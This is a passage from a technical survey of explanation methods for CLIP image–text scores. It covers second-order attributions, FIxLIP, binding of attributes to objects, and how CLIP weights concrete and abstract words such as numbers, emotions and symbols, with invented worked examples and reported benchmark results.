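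Separate maps for "red" and "blue" don't fully solve this, because each explains CLIP's score for a different text. In the full caption, the vector for "blue" also contains information from the words before it.

### Splitting the score into pairs

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived a way to fill in the table. They write the score as f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b), where g is the image encoder, h is the text encoder, a is the image and b is the caption. They also choose two reference inputs that should carry no information: a black image r_a, and a text r_b made only of padding tokens, which fill unused space. The derivation starts from a difference of four scores:

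D = f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

The second term subtracts the caption's score without the picture, and the third subtracts the picture's score without the caption. The last term adds back what those two terms both subtract.

The change in a function between two points is the integral of its derivative. D involves a change in both inputs, so it is a double integral, with x running from r_a to a and y from r_b to b:

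D = Σ_ij ∫∫ (∂²f / ∂x_i ∂y_j) dx_i dy_j

Here i numbers the entries of the image input and j those of the text input. Because f is a dot product, it equals Σ_k g_k(x) h_k(y), where k numbers the entries of the shared vectors. The two encoders work independently, so g doesn't depend on y and h doesn't depend on x. The double integral therefore separates into a product of two single ones:

D = Σ_ij Σ_k (∫ ∂g_k/∂x_i dx_i) (∫ ∂h_k/∂y_j dy_j)

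This step would fail for a model such as ALBEF, in which image and text attend to each other.

Moeller and colleagues compute each integral along a straight line from the reference to the real input. They take the derivatives at 50 evenly spaced points on the line and average them. The result is an integrated Jacobian, J (a Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives of a function that outputs a vector). Multiplying it by the distance travelled gives the integral, so the value for one pair of entries is

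A_ij = (a − r_a)_i (Σ_k J^a_ki J^b_kj) (b − r_b)_j

Each patch and each token has hundreds of entries. Adding up the values for each pair of patch and token gives a patch-by-word table. The table's total equals D, apart from the error of using 50 points.

Each patch contributes a part of the image vector, measured from the vector of the black image, and each word contributes a part of the text vector. The formula calculates the value of a patch-word pair as the dot product of their two parts. This invented example uses vectors with only two entries.

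| | Cube region (0.4, 0.1) | Sphere region (0.1, 0.4) | Word importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" (0.5, −0.2) | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| "blue" (−0.2, 0.5) | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| **Image map** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The word "red" counts slightly against the sphere, and "blue" against the cube. An image map would hide both penalties inside positive sums.

### How far to trust the table

The table's total equals D, which is close to the score only if the three scores with reference inputs are close to zero. CLIP's training doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on differences between scores. If a caption scored 0.30 with its photograph and 0.18 with a black image, the photograph scored 0.17 with the empty text, and the two references scored 0.19 with each other, D would be 0.14, and the table would account for less than half of the 0.30 score.

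This matters less when the table is used to compare two captions for the same picture. The terms without a caption cancel, so the difference between the two totals is the captions' score difference on the picture minus their score difference on the black image. This subtraction helps because it removes any preference CLIP has for one caption regardless of the picture.

A second limitation is that the values don't isolate individual words and patches. Tracing the score back to the raw input takes a lot of computation, so Moeller and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer of each encoder, where the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. The value for "cube" and a patch therefore reflects all the information at those two positions, which may include "red".

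Their deletion and insertion tests include a random patch order for comparison, which Zhao and colleagues' published tables lack. With the original CLIP, their method's area under the score curve was 16.33 for deletion (lower is better) and 24.43 for insertion (higher is better), against 20.47 for random order in both tests. Interaction-CAM, a simplified version that uses a single derivative instead of an average of 50 and sets the references to zero, scored 21.04 on deletion, slightly worse than random.

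Moeller and colleagues also ran a pointing game on about 3,500 pairs of COCO photographs and captions, using only the part of the table for the word naming an object. The highest value fell inside the object's box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for Interaction-CAM and 21.4% for multiplying each patch's final vector by each word's final vector. Word–patch similarities are therefore a poor substitute for an attribution of the score, at least in the original CLIP.

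*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* later used the method's token–patch values to predict which parts of a picture people prefer to look at.

### Does CLIP match nouns with the right objects?

Moeller and colleagues selected COCO photographs containing at least two different kinds of object, each appearing exactly once. They added up the table's values for each pairing of an object's name with an object's box. The total for a name and its own object's box was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the total for a name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. After they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO captions, the second figure rose to 70.1%.

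CLIP therefore often counts a mismatch against the caption instead of ignoring it, which a map without negative values can't show. But in about a third of cases, the name of one object didn't count against the other object. A negative value means that the region moves the image vector away from the word compared with a black image, so using a grey or blurred image as the reference could change some of the signs and therefore the exact share.

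In a second experiment, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object word in each caption with a plausible but wrong one. This has an advantage over deletion because the altered captions are ordinary sentences and don't resemble damaged input. They made 100 pairs of original and altered captions by hand from COCO. They generated others with the automatic method behind the Hard Negative Captions (HNC) dataset, using their own simple template of subject, predicate and object.

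| | COCO | HNC |
|---|---|---|
| Score fell | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Attribution between the word and the original object's box fell | 95.2% | 74.1% |

In HNC, the score fell more often than the attribution did, so in at least 15% of the pairs CLIP gave the wrong caption a lower score even though the changed word didn't lose attribution in the object's box. The drop in those pairs must have come from other words and regions or from what the table leaves out. So when CLIP prefers the correct caption, that doesn't guarantee that the expected region caused the preference.

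The failures often occur in scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. For each of three versions of CLIP, Moeller and colleagues looked at about 200 cases in which less than a fifth of the attribution for an object's name fell inside its box, and about half were scenes of this kind. CLIP's training would reward linking a word to things that usually appear with the object it names. If captions that mention a tennis racket mostly come with pictures of tennis courts, linking the word to the court works nearly as well as linking it to the racket.

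Results for single classes fit this account. In a CLIP model trained on the public LAION dataset, on average, 92% of the attribution for "sheep" fell inside the sheep's box, but only 7% of the attribution for "snowboard" fell inside the snowboard's. Some of this depends on the training data. Fine-tuning the LAION model on COCO captions, without giving it any boxes, raised its pointing accuracy from 63.3% to 83.2%.

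### FIxLIP

Baniecki and colleagues fill in the table without using gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of words and patches, records CLIP's score for each combination, and fits a formula that predicts the scores from what remains visible. For a set M of visible words and patches, the predicted score is

ŝ(M) = e_0 + Σ_i e_i + Σ_{i<j} e_ij

where both sums cover only the members of M. The constant e_0 is the predicted score with everything hidden. Each main effect e_i is what one word or patch adds by itself, and each pairwise term e_ij is what two of them add together beyond their main effects. The pairs can be a word and a patch, two words, or two patches.

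With only one word and one patch, four scores determine the formula exactly. In this invented example, the word is "cube" and the patch shows a cube.

| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| Patch only | 0.16 |
| Word only | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.28 |

The constant is 0.15, and the main effects are 0.01 for the patch and 0.02 for the word. The pairwise term is 0.28 − 0.17 − 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.10. This is the four-term difference that Moeller and colleagues start from, with hidden inputs as the references. The two methods therefore measure the same kind of quantity, one by using gradients and the other by hiding inputs.

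With more words and patches, no formula of this kind can match every score, so FIxLIP finds the best fit by least squares. It weights each combination by how likely it would be if each word and patch stayed visible with probability p. At p = 0.5 every combination counts equally, while at 0.7 combinations that leave most of the input visible get more weight. A higher p reduces the problem of damaged images, because an image with 30% of its patches missing looks more like CLIP's training data than one with 70% missing.

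The number of terms is a practical obstacle, because an input with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs. For large inputs, Baniecki and colleagues either keep only the word–patch pairs or first select the 72 words and patches with the strongest first-order values. They save time by encoding the masked images and masked texts separately, then scoring every masked image against every masked text. A thousand of each would give a million scores from 2,000 encoder runs.

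### Do main effects matter?

Baniecki and colleagues object that Moeller and colleagues' method covers only word–patch pairs. It leaves out the main effects of single words and patches, as well as word–word and patch–patch pairs. In their tests on 1,000 COCO pairs, FIxLIP was better than other attribution methods at choosing which words and patches to delete or insert. It also predicted more accurately how CLIP's scores would rank across randomly masked inputs. The other methods' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the actual scores.

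FIxLIP has an advantage in the ranking test because it fits masked scores, and the test measures how well it ranks masked scores. The COCO pairs were also the 1,000 that CLIP had scored highest, so the results provide little evidence about captions that match their images poorly.

The objection is right if the goal is to reconstruct the score. One of Baniecki and colleagues' examples shows an elephant and a small white bird. FIxLIP links the word "bird" to the patch that contains the bird, but the word's main effect is negative, so removing it might raise the score. A table with only word–patch pairs would miss this. But the pairwise term is the relevant one for matching words to regions, so leaving out main effects does little harm there.

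The pairwise terms can also reveal unintended matches. In a photograph whose caption contains "doll" and "parking meters", the strongest pair linked the text token "doll" to an image patch showing the word "dollar". CLIP can recognise writing in images, and here it seems to have matched the spelling. A first-order map might highlight the same patch, but a reader could easily attribute the highlight to "parking meters".

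### The multi-object pointing test

Baniecki and colleagues built a pointing game to test how well an explanation matches words to image regions. They put four ImageNet photographs in a grid, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and paired the grid with a text that named one to four of the objects. A value between a word and the photograph of its object counts as correct if it is positive, and a value between a word and any other photograph counts as correct if it is negative. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the correct entries divided by the sum of all the absolute values. They give the chance score as 0.25.

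The results are averages over 500 inputs for CLIP's ViT-B/32 version. For comparison, the table includes first-order Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a word or patch over all possible sets of the others.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
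| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP's scores fall as objects are added because its map has no negative values and every word in the text shares the same map. With two objects, even a perfect map puts half of its relevance on each, so half of each word's relevance falls on the wrong photograph. The limit is therefore 1/2 for two objects, 1/3 for three and 1/4 for four, and Grad-ECLIP scores close to it each time. (A 7 × 7 grid doesn't divide evenly into quarters, which may be why 0.28 is slightly over the limit.) The test shows that first-order maps don't capture which word goes with which region, however good they are otherwise.

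Chance is also higher than 0.25 for methods that give both positive and negative values. A table of random numbers with random signs would score 0.5, because the scoring rule would give credit for half of its values. Both second-order methods still score well above that. Moeller and colleagues' method scores higher than FIxLIP whenever the text names more than one object, even though it did worse on masked inputs, so which method is better depends on the question being asked.

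Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, found a way to get the pairing out of first-order methods. They hide some of the words, compute the map again, and record how each patch's value changes. If m_i(S) is the value of patch i when only the words in S are visible, the contribution of "red" to that patch in the text "red cube" is

½ [m_i(red) − m_i(none)] + ½ [m_i(red, cube) − m_i(cube)]

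This is the Shapley value of "red", computed on the map instead of on CLIP's score. For four objects and CLIP's ViT-B/16 version, the procedure raised Grad-ECLIP from 0.25 to 0.84 and GAME from 0.25 to 0.90. In the same comparison, Moeller and colleagues' method reached 0.86 and FIxLIP 0.79. So the older methods can find the right regions for each word if the user varies the text.

### Why matching nouns isn't binding

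The texts in the grid test contain only nouns, and a bag-of-words scorer could get a perfect score on it. Adding adjectives wouldn't necessarily change that. The next table shows invented values for a scorer with no binding, given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere.

| | Cube region | Sphere region |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "cube" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "blue" | 0 | 0.1 |
| "sphere" | 0 | 0.1 |

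Every word goes with the right region, but the scorer produces the same table, with the same total of 0.4, for the caption "blue cube and red sphere", because that caption has the same words. If each word–region value depends only on the word and the region, swapping the adjectives can't change the score.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, states the general version. For an image I, a caption T and the same caption with its attributes swapped, T′, the binding margin is

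M = g(I) · (h(T) − h(T′))

CLIP chooses the right caption if M is positive. If the text encoder's output depends only on which words are present, T and T′ get the same vector, and M is zero for every image and every image encoder. A model with such a text encoder can still score "cube" above "cone" for a picture of a cube, so nouns can match the right objects even when binding is impossible. CLIP's text encoder does take word order into account, so M isn't exactly zero. But Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP chose the correct attributes over swapped ones only 50% to 56% of the time on three sets of rendered scenes.

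*BindCLIP* (2026) reports results for scores that add up word–patch similarities. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of correct and altered captions, every such score did worse than CLIP's ordinary score. Both captions can match the same region without penalty, so adding up similarities measures whether things are present, not how they are assigned.

Distinguishing "red cube" from "red" plus "cube" takes a three-way term that involves "red", "cube" and the cube's region. Neither second-order method has one. FIxLIP has a term for "red" with "cube", but that term doesn't involve a region. If CLIP binds the words, FIxLIP's fit has to spread the effect over the pairwise terms. In Moeller and colleagues' table, the effect can go unnoticed in the row for "cube", whose vector already contains information from "red".

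### Two words and one region

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli do compute terms for two words and a region. When the text contains only those two words, the term for patch i is another four-term difference:

m_i(red, cube) − m_i(red) − m_i(cube) + m_i(none)

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli show examples from MetaCLIP 2, a successor to CLIP. In a picture of two dogs, the map for the text token "york" highlights both, while the map for the pair "york" and "shire" highlights only the Yorkshire terrier. The map for the pair "black" and "dog" also differs from the one for "dog". The first example pairs two pieces of one word, not an attribute and an object. The second is closer to binding, but they give only examples of these pair maps and don't test how often the maps are right.

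Grad-ECLIP's positive-part step also makes the three-way term less reliable as evidence of binding. Before that step, the term depends only on the leftover part of the phrase vector, where any binding has to come from, so it is very informative. After the step, plain addition can make the term nonzero by itself. For the blue toy in the earlier example, "toy" contributed 0.4 and "red" −0.4, which add up to 0 for "red toy". The finished maps have 0.4 for "toy", 0 for "red" and 0 for "red toy". If the map with no words is also 0, the three-way term is 0 − 0 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.4, although the two words don't interact.

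### Tests with swapped attributes

Moeller and colleagues' caption experiment could test binding if it swapped two adjectives instead of replacing an object word, then compared the tables for the two captions. The difference between the tables' totals would be CLIP's binding margin, corrected for the black image, and the entries would show which words and regions it came from. No published study seems to have done this.

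*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a map of which word goes with which region, by comparing each word's vector with each patch's vector. In its example caption, "A yellow cylinder and a red cube", "red" matches the cylinder better than the cube. Word order may explain this, because the vector for "red" can contain information from "yellow cylinder" but not from the later word "cube". If so, evidence that CLIP binds an adjective to its noun should appear in the noun's matches, and a match between "red" and the wrong object doesn't prove that CLIP has confused the two objects.

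Zhang and colleagues then correct the word vectors, average each word's similarity to the five patches it matches best, and mix the result with CLIP's own score. On three benchmarks of swapped attributes, this raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 5.3, 0 and 3.1 percentage points. FG-CLIP, a version trained to match phrases with regions, gained 19.8, 11.0 and 13.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original CLIP gains little because its individual patches and words are poorly aligned. That fits the 21.4% pointing accuracy of simple word–patch products. Like other similarity maps, though, these values don't explain CLIP's own score.

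*Flow-CLIP* (2026) also comes close, by showing the strength of patch responses next to the score margins for pairs of captions, including pairs that differ in their attributes. The comparison is qualitative and based on example pictures, so it doesn't measure how closely the responses and margins are related.

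## Which abstract words does CLIP use, and what does it tie them to?

When a map for "dog" highlights the dog, anyone can check it against the dog's outline. The words "holding", "three" and "nostalgia" have no outline to check against. Their maps still highlight something, and a reader can usually think of a reason why that place makes sense. Abstract words also differ in what a picture can show of them:

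| Kind of word | Examples | What makes the word fit a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Relations and comparisons | "left", "behind", "bigger" | The position or size of one object relative to another |
| Actions | "holding", "feeding" | A pose, usually together with an object |
| Number | "two", "three" | The size of a group |
| Affective and cultural concepts | "nostalgia", "justice" | Nothing fixed: perhaps a symbol, a facial expression or a whole scene |

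Several studies measure how much CLIP's scores depend on relations, actions and numbers. But published relevance maps for actions cover only a few verbs, and systematic map studies of emotional or cultural words in CLIP are hard to find.

### Do concrete words count for more?

Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to measure word importance in captions from COCO's validation set. They divided each word's value by the highest value in its caption, then averaged the results for each of the 1,000 most common words over the captions that contain it. They compared these averages with concreteness ratings from a database of about 40,000 English words.

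More concrete words had higher importance, and concreteness accounted for about a third of the variation in importance between words (r² = 0.32, p < 0.001). Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned concrete visual concepts better than abstract ones and relies on them more.

Word order could produce part of this trend, because a word's vector can include information from earlier words but not from later ones. In English, most adjectives come before their nouns and prepositions come before their objects, so a noun may get credit for what those words contributed. Comparing "the small cube" with "the cube is small" would test this, because the adjective comes last in the second text.

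Grammar is another possible cause. The most common words in English captions include "a", "of" and "with", and Zhao and colleagues don't mention removing them. These words don't refer to anything visible and do little to distinguish one picture from another. A regression on nouns alone would show whether concreteness matters beyond the difference between nouns and these function words.

Dividing by the highest value also makes a word's importance depend on the other words in the caption. Suppose "left" has a raw value of 0.1 in two captions. If the top word has 0.2 in one caption and 0.4 in the other, the importance of "left" is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A word that often appears with nouns that have high raw values will therefore look unimportant.

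The regression also provides little evidence about words like "justice", because COCO captions describe what is visible in everyday photographs and rarely contain such abstract nouns. The words at the abstract end of the scale are probably mostly function words, relational words and vague adjectives.

### Is it just word frequency?

Word frequency doesn't seem to explain why concrete words matter more to CLIP. Zhao and colleagues saw no obvious relationship between a word's frequency and its importance. Many frequent abstract words had low importance, while some rare concrete words had high importance. They counted words in OpenWebText, a public collection of text from the web, because OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training captions.

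This is weak evidence against a frequency effect, because OpenWebText contains web pages, not captions, and the two have different vocabularies. "Frisbee", for example, is probably much more common in captions than in news articles. A better test would use a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION data, because researchers could then count words in the captions it learned from.

The number of pictures a word fits might predict its importance to CLIP better than its frequency or concreteness does, though no one seems to have tested this. During training, a word helps CLIP match a caption to its picture only if it fits that picture better than the others in the batch. "Frisbee" rules out nearly all the others, so it helps more than "standing", which fits many of them.

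### When one word dominates the caption

The earlier *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) found a similar pattern with a different method. It used GAME to measure word importance for matching images and captions in COCO's validation set, then averaged the results by part of speech. Nouns had much higher importance than adjectives or prepositions. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies used COCO captions, and the word-order problem affects both.

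Paiss and colleagues also used StyleCLIP, a program that edits a portrait to raise CLIP's score for a given text. For "A person with purple hair", it coloured the person's shirt and the background purple. Purple anywhere in the picture was enough to raise the score, as it would be for a model that counts word matches.

In other cases, CLIP neglected a concrete noun. FuseDream, an image generator guided by CLIP, begins by selecting candidate images with high scores. For "a photo of a flaming dog", most of the candidates showed flames. For "a photo of a strawberry muffin", all of them showed strawberries, and the final images were shaped like strawberries instead of muffins. "Muffin" was neglected even though it is as concrete as "strawberry", and the adjective "flaming" outweighed the noun "dog". Such cases are not visible in the averages for parts of speech.

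As a remedy, Paiss and colleagues added a reward for the relevance of chosen words to the optimisation:

reward = λ · (1/|S|) Σ R(s)

Here S is the set of words that should count, such as "purple" and "hair", R(s) is the relevance of word s, and λ sets the strength of the reward. People rated from 1 to 5 how well each edited image matched its text. With the reward, the average rating rose from 1.17 to 2.29 for the purple hair and from 2.92 to 4.28 for "A man with a beard".

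Raising the values for the neglected words moved the image closer to what the text described, which is useful evidence about word importance. But the ratings cover only images that the reward changed, so they don't show how often the reward helps.

Spatial words, such as "on" in "a vase on a table", didn't reliably put objects in the right places. Paiss and colleagues therefore had the user draw a box for each object rather than trying to increase the importance of "on". They rewarded images whose relevance map for each object stayed inside its box. CLIP's map for "vase" was good enough to guide the vase into position.

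### Which wrong words does CLIP penalise?

High importance in a correct caption shows that a word helped to raise the score, but not whether the score would fall if the word were wrong. Nam, Im and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* by looking for words with negative values.

CLIP4DM modifies GAME in two ways. It keeps the negative products of attention weight and gradient, which GAME sets to zero. It also averages the results over the last three layers of the text encoder instead of multiplying them across layers, because multiplying two negative values would give a positive one. It then takes the values in the row for the end token and flags any word whose value falls below a fixed threshold.

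FOIL is a set of COCO captions in which one noun has been swapped for a similar one. The word with the lowest value was the swapped-in noun 73.2% of the time with ViT-B/32 and 83.6% of the time with the larger ViT-H/14.

A harder test used 955 pairs of prompts and generated images. People had marked the prompt words that didn't match the image, and these could be many kinds of word.

| Part of speech | Share of the wrong words that the method flagged | Share of its flags that were right |
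|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| Verbs | 20.5% | 56.7% |
| Adjectives | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| Adverbs | 18.2% | 44.4% |
| Prepositions | 13.0% | 27.8% |
| Numbers | 7.6% | 50.0% |

The method missed most wrong verbs, but its flags were correct more often for verbs than for nouns. CLIP's scores therefore contain some information about actions.

The method fails differently on numbers and prepositions. It found only about one in thirteen wrong numbers, but half of the numbers it flagged were actually wrong. Because the threshold is the same for every word, a wrong number with a small negative value can go unflagged even though the sign is correct. CLIP may detect the mismatch but give it little weight. A separate threshold for each part of speech would help to test this. The method also found few of the wrong prepositions, but few of the prepositions it flagged were actually wrong, so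 a more lenient threshold would probably add many false alarms. This fits the CLEVR maps, which hardly responded to "left".

The last column also depends on how many words of each type were wrong. If annotators rarely marked prepositions as wrong, even a reasonable method would have a low share of correct flags for them.

Nam and colleagues also tried deleting words one at a time and picking the one whose removal raised the score most. On another set of captions with swapped nouns, this method correctly identified the wrong word 56.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for CLIP4DM. This is surprising because deletion measures CLIP's actual response. But deleting a word can leave an odd or ungrammatical caption, which may itself change the score. Replacing "left" with "right" is therefore a better test than deleting "left".

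### Hands, legs and sticks

Grad-ECLIP's maps for verbs highlight plausible places. The map for "holding" highlights the hands, and the map for "standing" highlights the legs and some upright sticks. In a picture of people with sheep, adding "feed" to the text makes the map highlight the people's hands as well as the sheep. Zhao and colleagues caution that such observations are based on a small set of examples.

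In each case, the map highlights something that already has its own word. A map for "hands" would presumably look much like the map for "holding". CLIP may have learned only that captions containing "holding" tend to accompany pictures with visible hands, without distinguishing holding from waving or pointing.

Two photographs of the same person in the same pose, one with a cup and one without, would help distinguish these explanations. If CLIP uses the grip, removing the cup should lower the score for "holding" much more than the score for "hands". If both scores hardly change, CLIP is probably using the hands alone.

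As Zhao and colleagues suggest, CLIP may count the sticks as standing, in the broader sense that people also use for posts in a field. Or it may respond to any thin vertical shape. One way to test this would be to compare CLIP's scores for "standing" on a picture of someone standing behind a shop counter, with their legs hidden, and a picture of vertical stripes on a wall. If the person scored high and the stripes low, the broader meaning would be more likely. The opposite result would suggest that CLIP relies on vertical shapes.

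For relations and comparisons, it is unclear what a relevance map should highlight. "Bigger" is true of an object only because another is smaller, so a good map might highlight both. A map for "the bigger dog" that highlights only that dog would look more convincing, even though CLIP might highlight it simply because it fills more patches.

### Can a map show "three"?

Maps for "three dogs" and "dogs" should presumably both highlight every dog in the picture. If the picture contains only two dogs, a map for "three dogs" can still highlight both. Since a map only gives values to places, it has no obvious way to show that CLIP counted the dogs.

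Image vectors provide a better test. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether the change from two to three moves the image vector in the same direction across pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. They tested 46 image encoders.

Within each kind of picture, they matched every image of "two" with an image of "three", choosing the pairs so that the total distance between their vectors was as small as possible. If e_k is the vector for "two" in pair k and e′_k the vector for "three", the average direction is

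v = (1/n) Σ_k (e′_k − e_k)

They then computed the cosine between v and the differences e′_k − e_k for another kind of picture. They left the tested pair out of the average when testing a direction on the same kind of picture. A cosine near 1 would mean that the change from two to three always moves the vector in the same direction, while unrelated directions should give values near zero.

The table shows results for a CLIP model. Each row gives the pictures the direction came from, and each column gives the pictures used to test it.

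| | Dots | Fingers | Digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

All twelve cosines between different kinds of picture were significantly higher than for randomly paired images. For a vision transformer trained on category labels, eight of the twelve were indistinguishable from random. CLIP therefore seems to have a shared but weak direction for the change from two to three, with cosines averaging only 0.19 between different kinds of picture, compared with 0.66 within one kind.

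The amount of the picture covered is a possible confound, because three spheres cover more than two. This could explain some of the similarity between spheres, dots and fingers, but it is less likely to explain the handwritten digits, since a "3" doesn't contain more objects than a "2". The positive values between digits and fingers suggest that CLIP connects written numerals with quantities to some extent.

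Sonthalia and colleagues found something similar for the change from clean to dirty. In CLIP, the clean-to-dirty directions for carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms were significantly aligned in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Across all models, concepts whose visual cues stay the same transferred best. The dog-to-horse direction passed 99.3% of the comparisons between photographs, sketches and other styles, while the two-to-three direction passed 46.9%.

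These results concern only image vectors, so they don't show that CLIP uses the word "three" correctly. CLIP4DM's poor results for numbers suggest that the text score depends little on any number information in the image vector. A direct test would compare the direction that encodes number in the image vectors with the difference between the text vectors for "three dogs" and "two dogs". If the two were nearly perpendicular, the image vector could contain the number without affecting which caption scores higher.

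### Emotion in faces and scenes

Some of the best recent evidence on emotion comes from larger models that generate text, not from CLIP. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise using short stories, photographs of faces, generated portraits and generated scenes.

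For each emotion, they averaged a model's internal vectors over many examples and subtracted the average for all six emotions. They also removed directions that account for much of the variation among neutral examples. They then compared the resulting emotion vector with the vector at each patch of a picture. In their examples, the 30% of patches most similar to the emotion vector often covered expressive parts of the face.

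These pictures have two limitations as maps of emotion. The display always highlights 30% of the patches, even if none of them has much to do with the emotion. The vectors in these examples also came from photographs of faces, so we would expect them to match facial features. The same test on a funeral or a birthday party with no visible faces would show more about whether the model recognises sadness or happiness in general.

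The relations among the six emotion vectors depended more on the example pictures than on the model. Xing and colleagues compared these relations on a scale where 1 means identical. The median similarity was 0.99 between different models given the same examples, and 0.90 when the same model was given different sets of examples. In one collection of faces, disgust was closer to happiness than in the other sources, where it was more often near anger and fear. A map for "disgust" based on one collection may therefore reflect that collection's photographs as much as the emotion.

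Xing and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's predictions. Adding emotion vectors at the image positions changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the test faces on average, but the predicted gender for only 2%. This is stronger evidence than the highlighted patches because it shows that the vectors influence judgements about emotion in particular. An equivalent test in CLIP would change the image vector and measure how the scores for "sad" and for unrelated words change.

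### Symbols and associations in CLIP's neurons

The classic evidence for CLIP itself comes from individual neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes neurons in the image encoder that respond to the same concept in different forms, including a group of emotion neurons. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes them as generalising across the literal and the iconic, so such a neuron could respond both to a photograph of something and to a symbol for it.

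The associations can also be harmful. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports one neuron that links terrorism with Islam and another that links immigration with Mexico. A map for "immigration" might therefore highlight something Mexican in a picture unrelated to migration. The map could accurately show what CLIP relies on, but the highlighted region would reflect a stereotype in its training data.

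A neuron that responds to an emotion also doesn't show how CLIP uses the corresponding word, because the score combines many neurons and one neuron's response may have little effect on the score for "sad". Concept decompositions, such as the one by Peirone and colleagues, are closer to the score because they compare the image vector with the text vectors of many concepts. But if a decomposition lists "nostalgia" among an image's concepts, it doesn't show which part of the image is responsible.

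### Why concept maps mostly leave abstract words out

Some methods can draw a map for almost any concept in a dictionary, but researchers have mostly used them for concrete ones. In *Concept Visualization*, Giulivi and Boracchi (2024) built maps from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They kept about 7,000 of its 117,000 concepts, all physical objects or broader categories of objects. They left out abstract concepts such as "happiness" because they considered them irrelevant for visual representation.

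The maps cover general categories, such as "feline" and "food", which are abstract in the sense that they include many different things. The method cuts the picture into overlapping squares and runs each through CLIP as a separate image. It then ranks a concept's dictionary definition against the other definitions by how well each matches the square. For a general category, it uses the best rank among the category and everything below it in WordNet.

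The map for "feline" can highlight a tiger because CLIP matched the tiger with the definition of "tiger". WordNet, not CLIP, supplies the information that a tiger is a feline. Giulivi and Boracchi also tested the category's own definition, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For separating hoofed animals from bears, the definition of "ungulate" alone scored 0.743, and including the narrower categories raised this to 0.956. For separating birds from hunting dogs, the definition of "bird" alone scored 0.995. CLIP seems to recognize some general categories from their own definitions, but others mainly from the definitions of their members.

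*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) also emphasizes visible things. It draws a map for each concept that contributes to a classification and checks the maps against the outlines of birds. Maps for concepts that supported the classification fell on the bird, while maps for concepts that counted against it hardly overlapped with the bird. This check works for a concept like a red wing, but not for "freedom", which has no outline to compare with a map, even if CLIP associates the word with a bird in flight.

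### What would "love" on a heart mean?

Suppose a Valentine's card shows a red heart, some roses and the word "love", and the relevance map for "love" is warmest on the heart. CLIP may have learned that the heart shape symbolizes love. It may also have learned that captions for Valentine's cards often contain "love", so anything typical of such cards raises the score. Or the printed word may be raising the score, especially if it is inside the heart.

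Lettering in an image can strongly affect how CLIP labels it. In one example in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appeared eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A relevance map can't show that the letters matter more than the shape if both fall within the same patches.

Changing one part of the card at a time would help distinguish these explanations. The table gives the expected effect on the score for "love" if CLIP relied on only one of them.

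| Change to the card | CLIP uses the heart shape | CLIP uses the general look of the card | CLIP uses the lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the heart with a red star | Falls | Changes little | Changes little |
| Replace the roses and border with a plain background | Changes little | Falls | Changes little |
| Replace "love" with "lamp" in the same lettering | Changes little | Changes little | Falls |

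A star is better than a blank patch because the card still looks like an ordinary picture. All three changes might lower the score, and the size of each drop would suggest how much that part contributed.

The star could also lower the score for reasons unrelated to love, for instance because it makes the card look odd. A control word helps to measure this:

effect = [S(heart, "love") − S(star, "love")] − [S(heart, "hate") − S(star, "hate")]

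In an invented example, replacing the heart lowers the score for "love" from 0.27 to 0.23 and the score for "hate" from 0.22 to 0.20. The effect specific to "love" is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the other half of the drop came from something that affected both words. Using "heart" as a second control word would show whether CLIP treats "love" as little more than another name for the shape.

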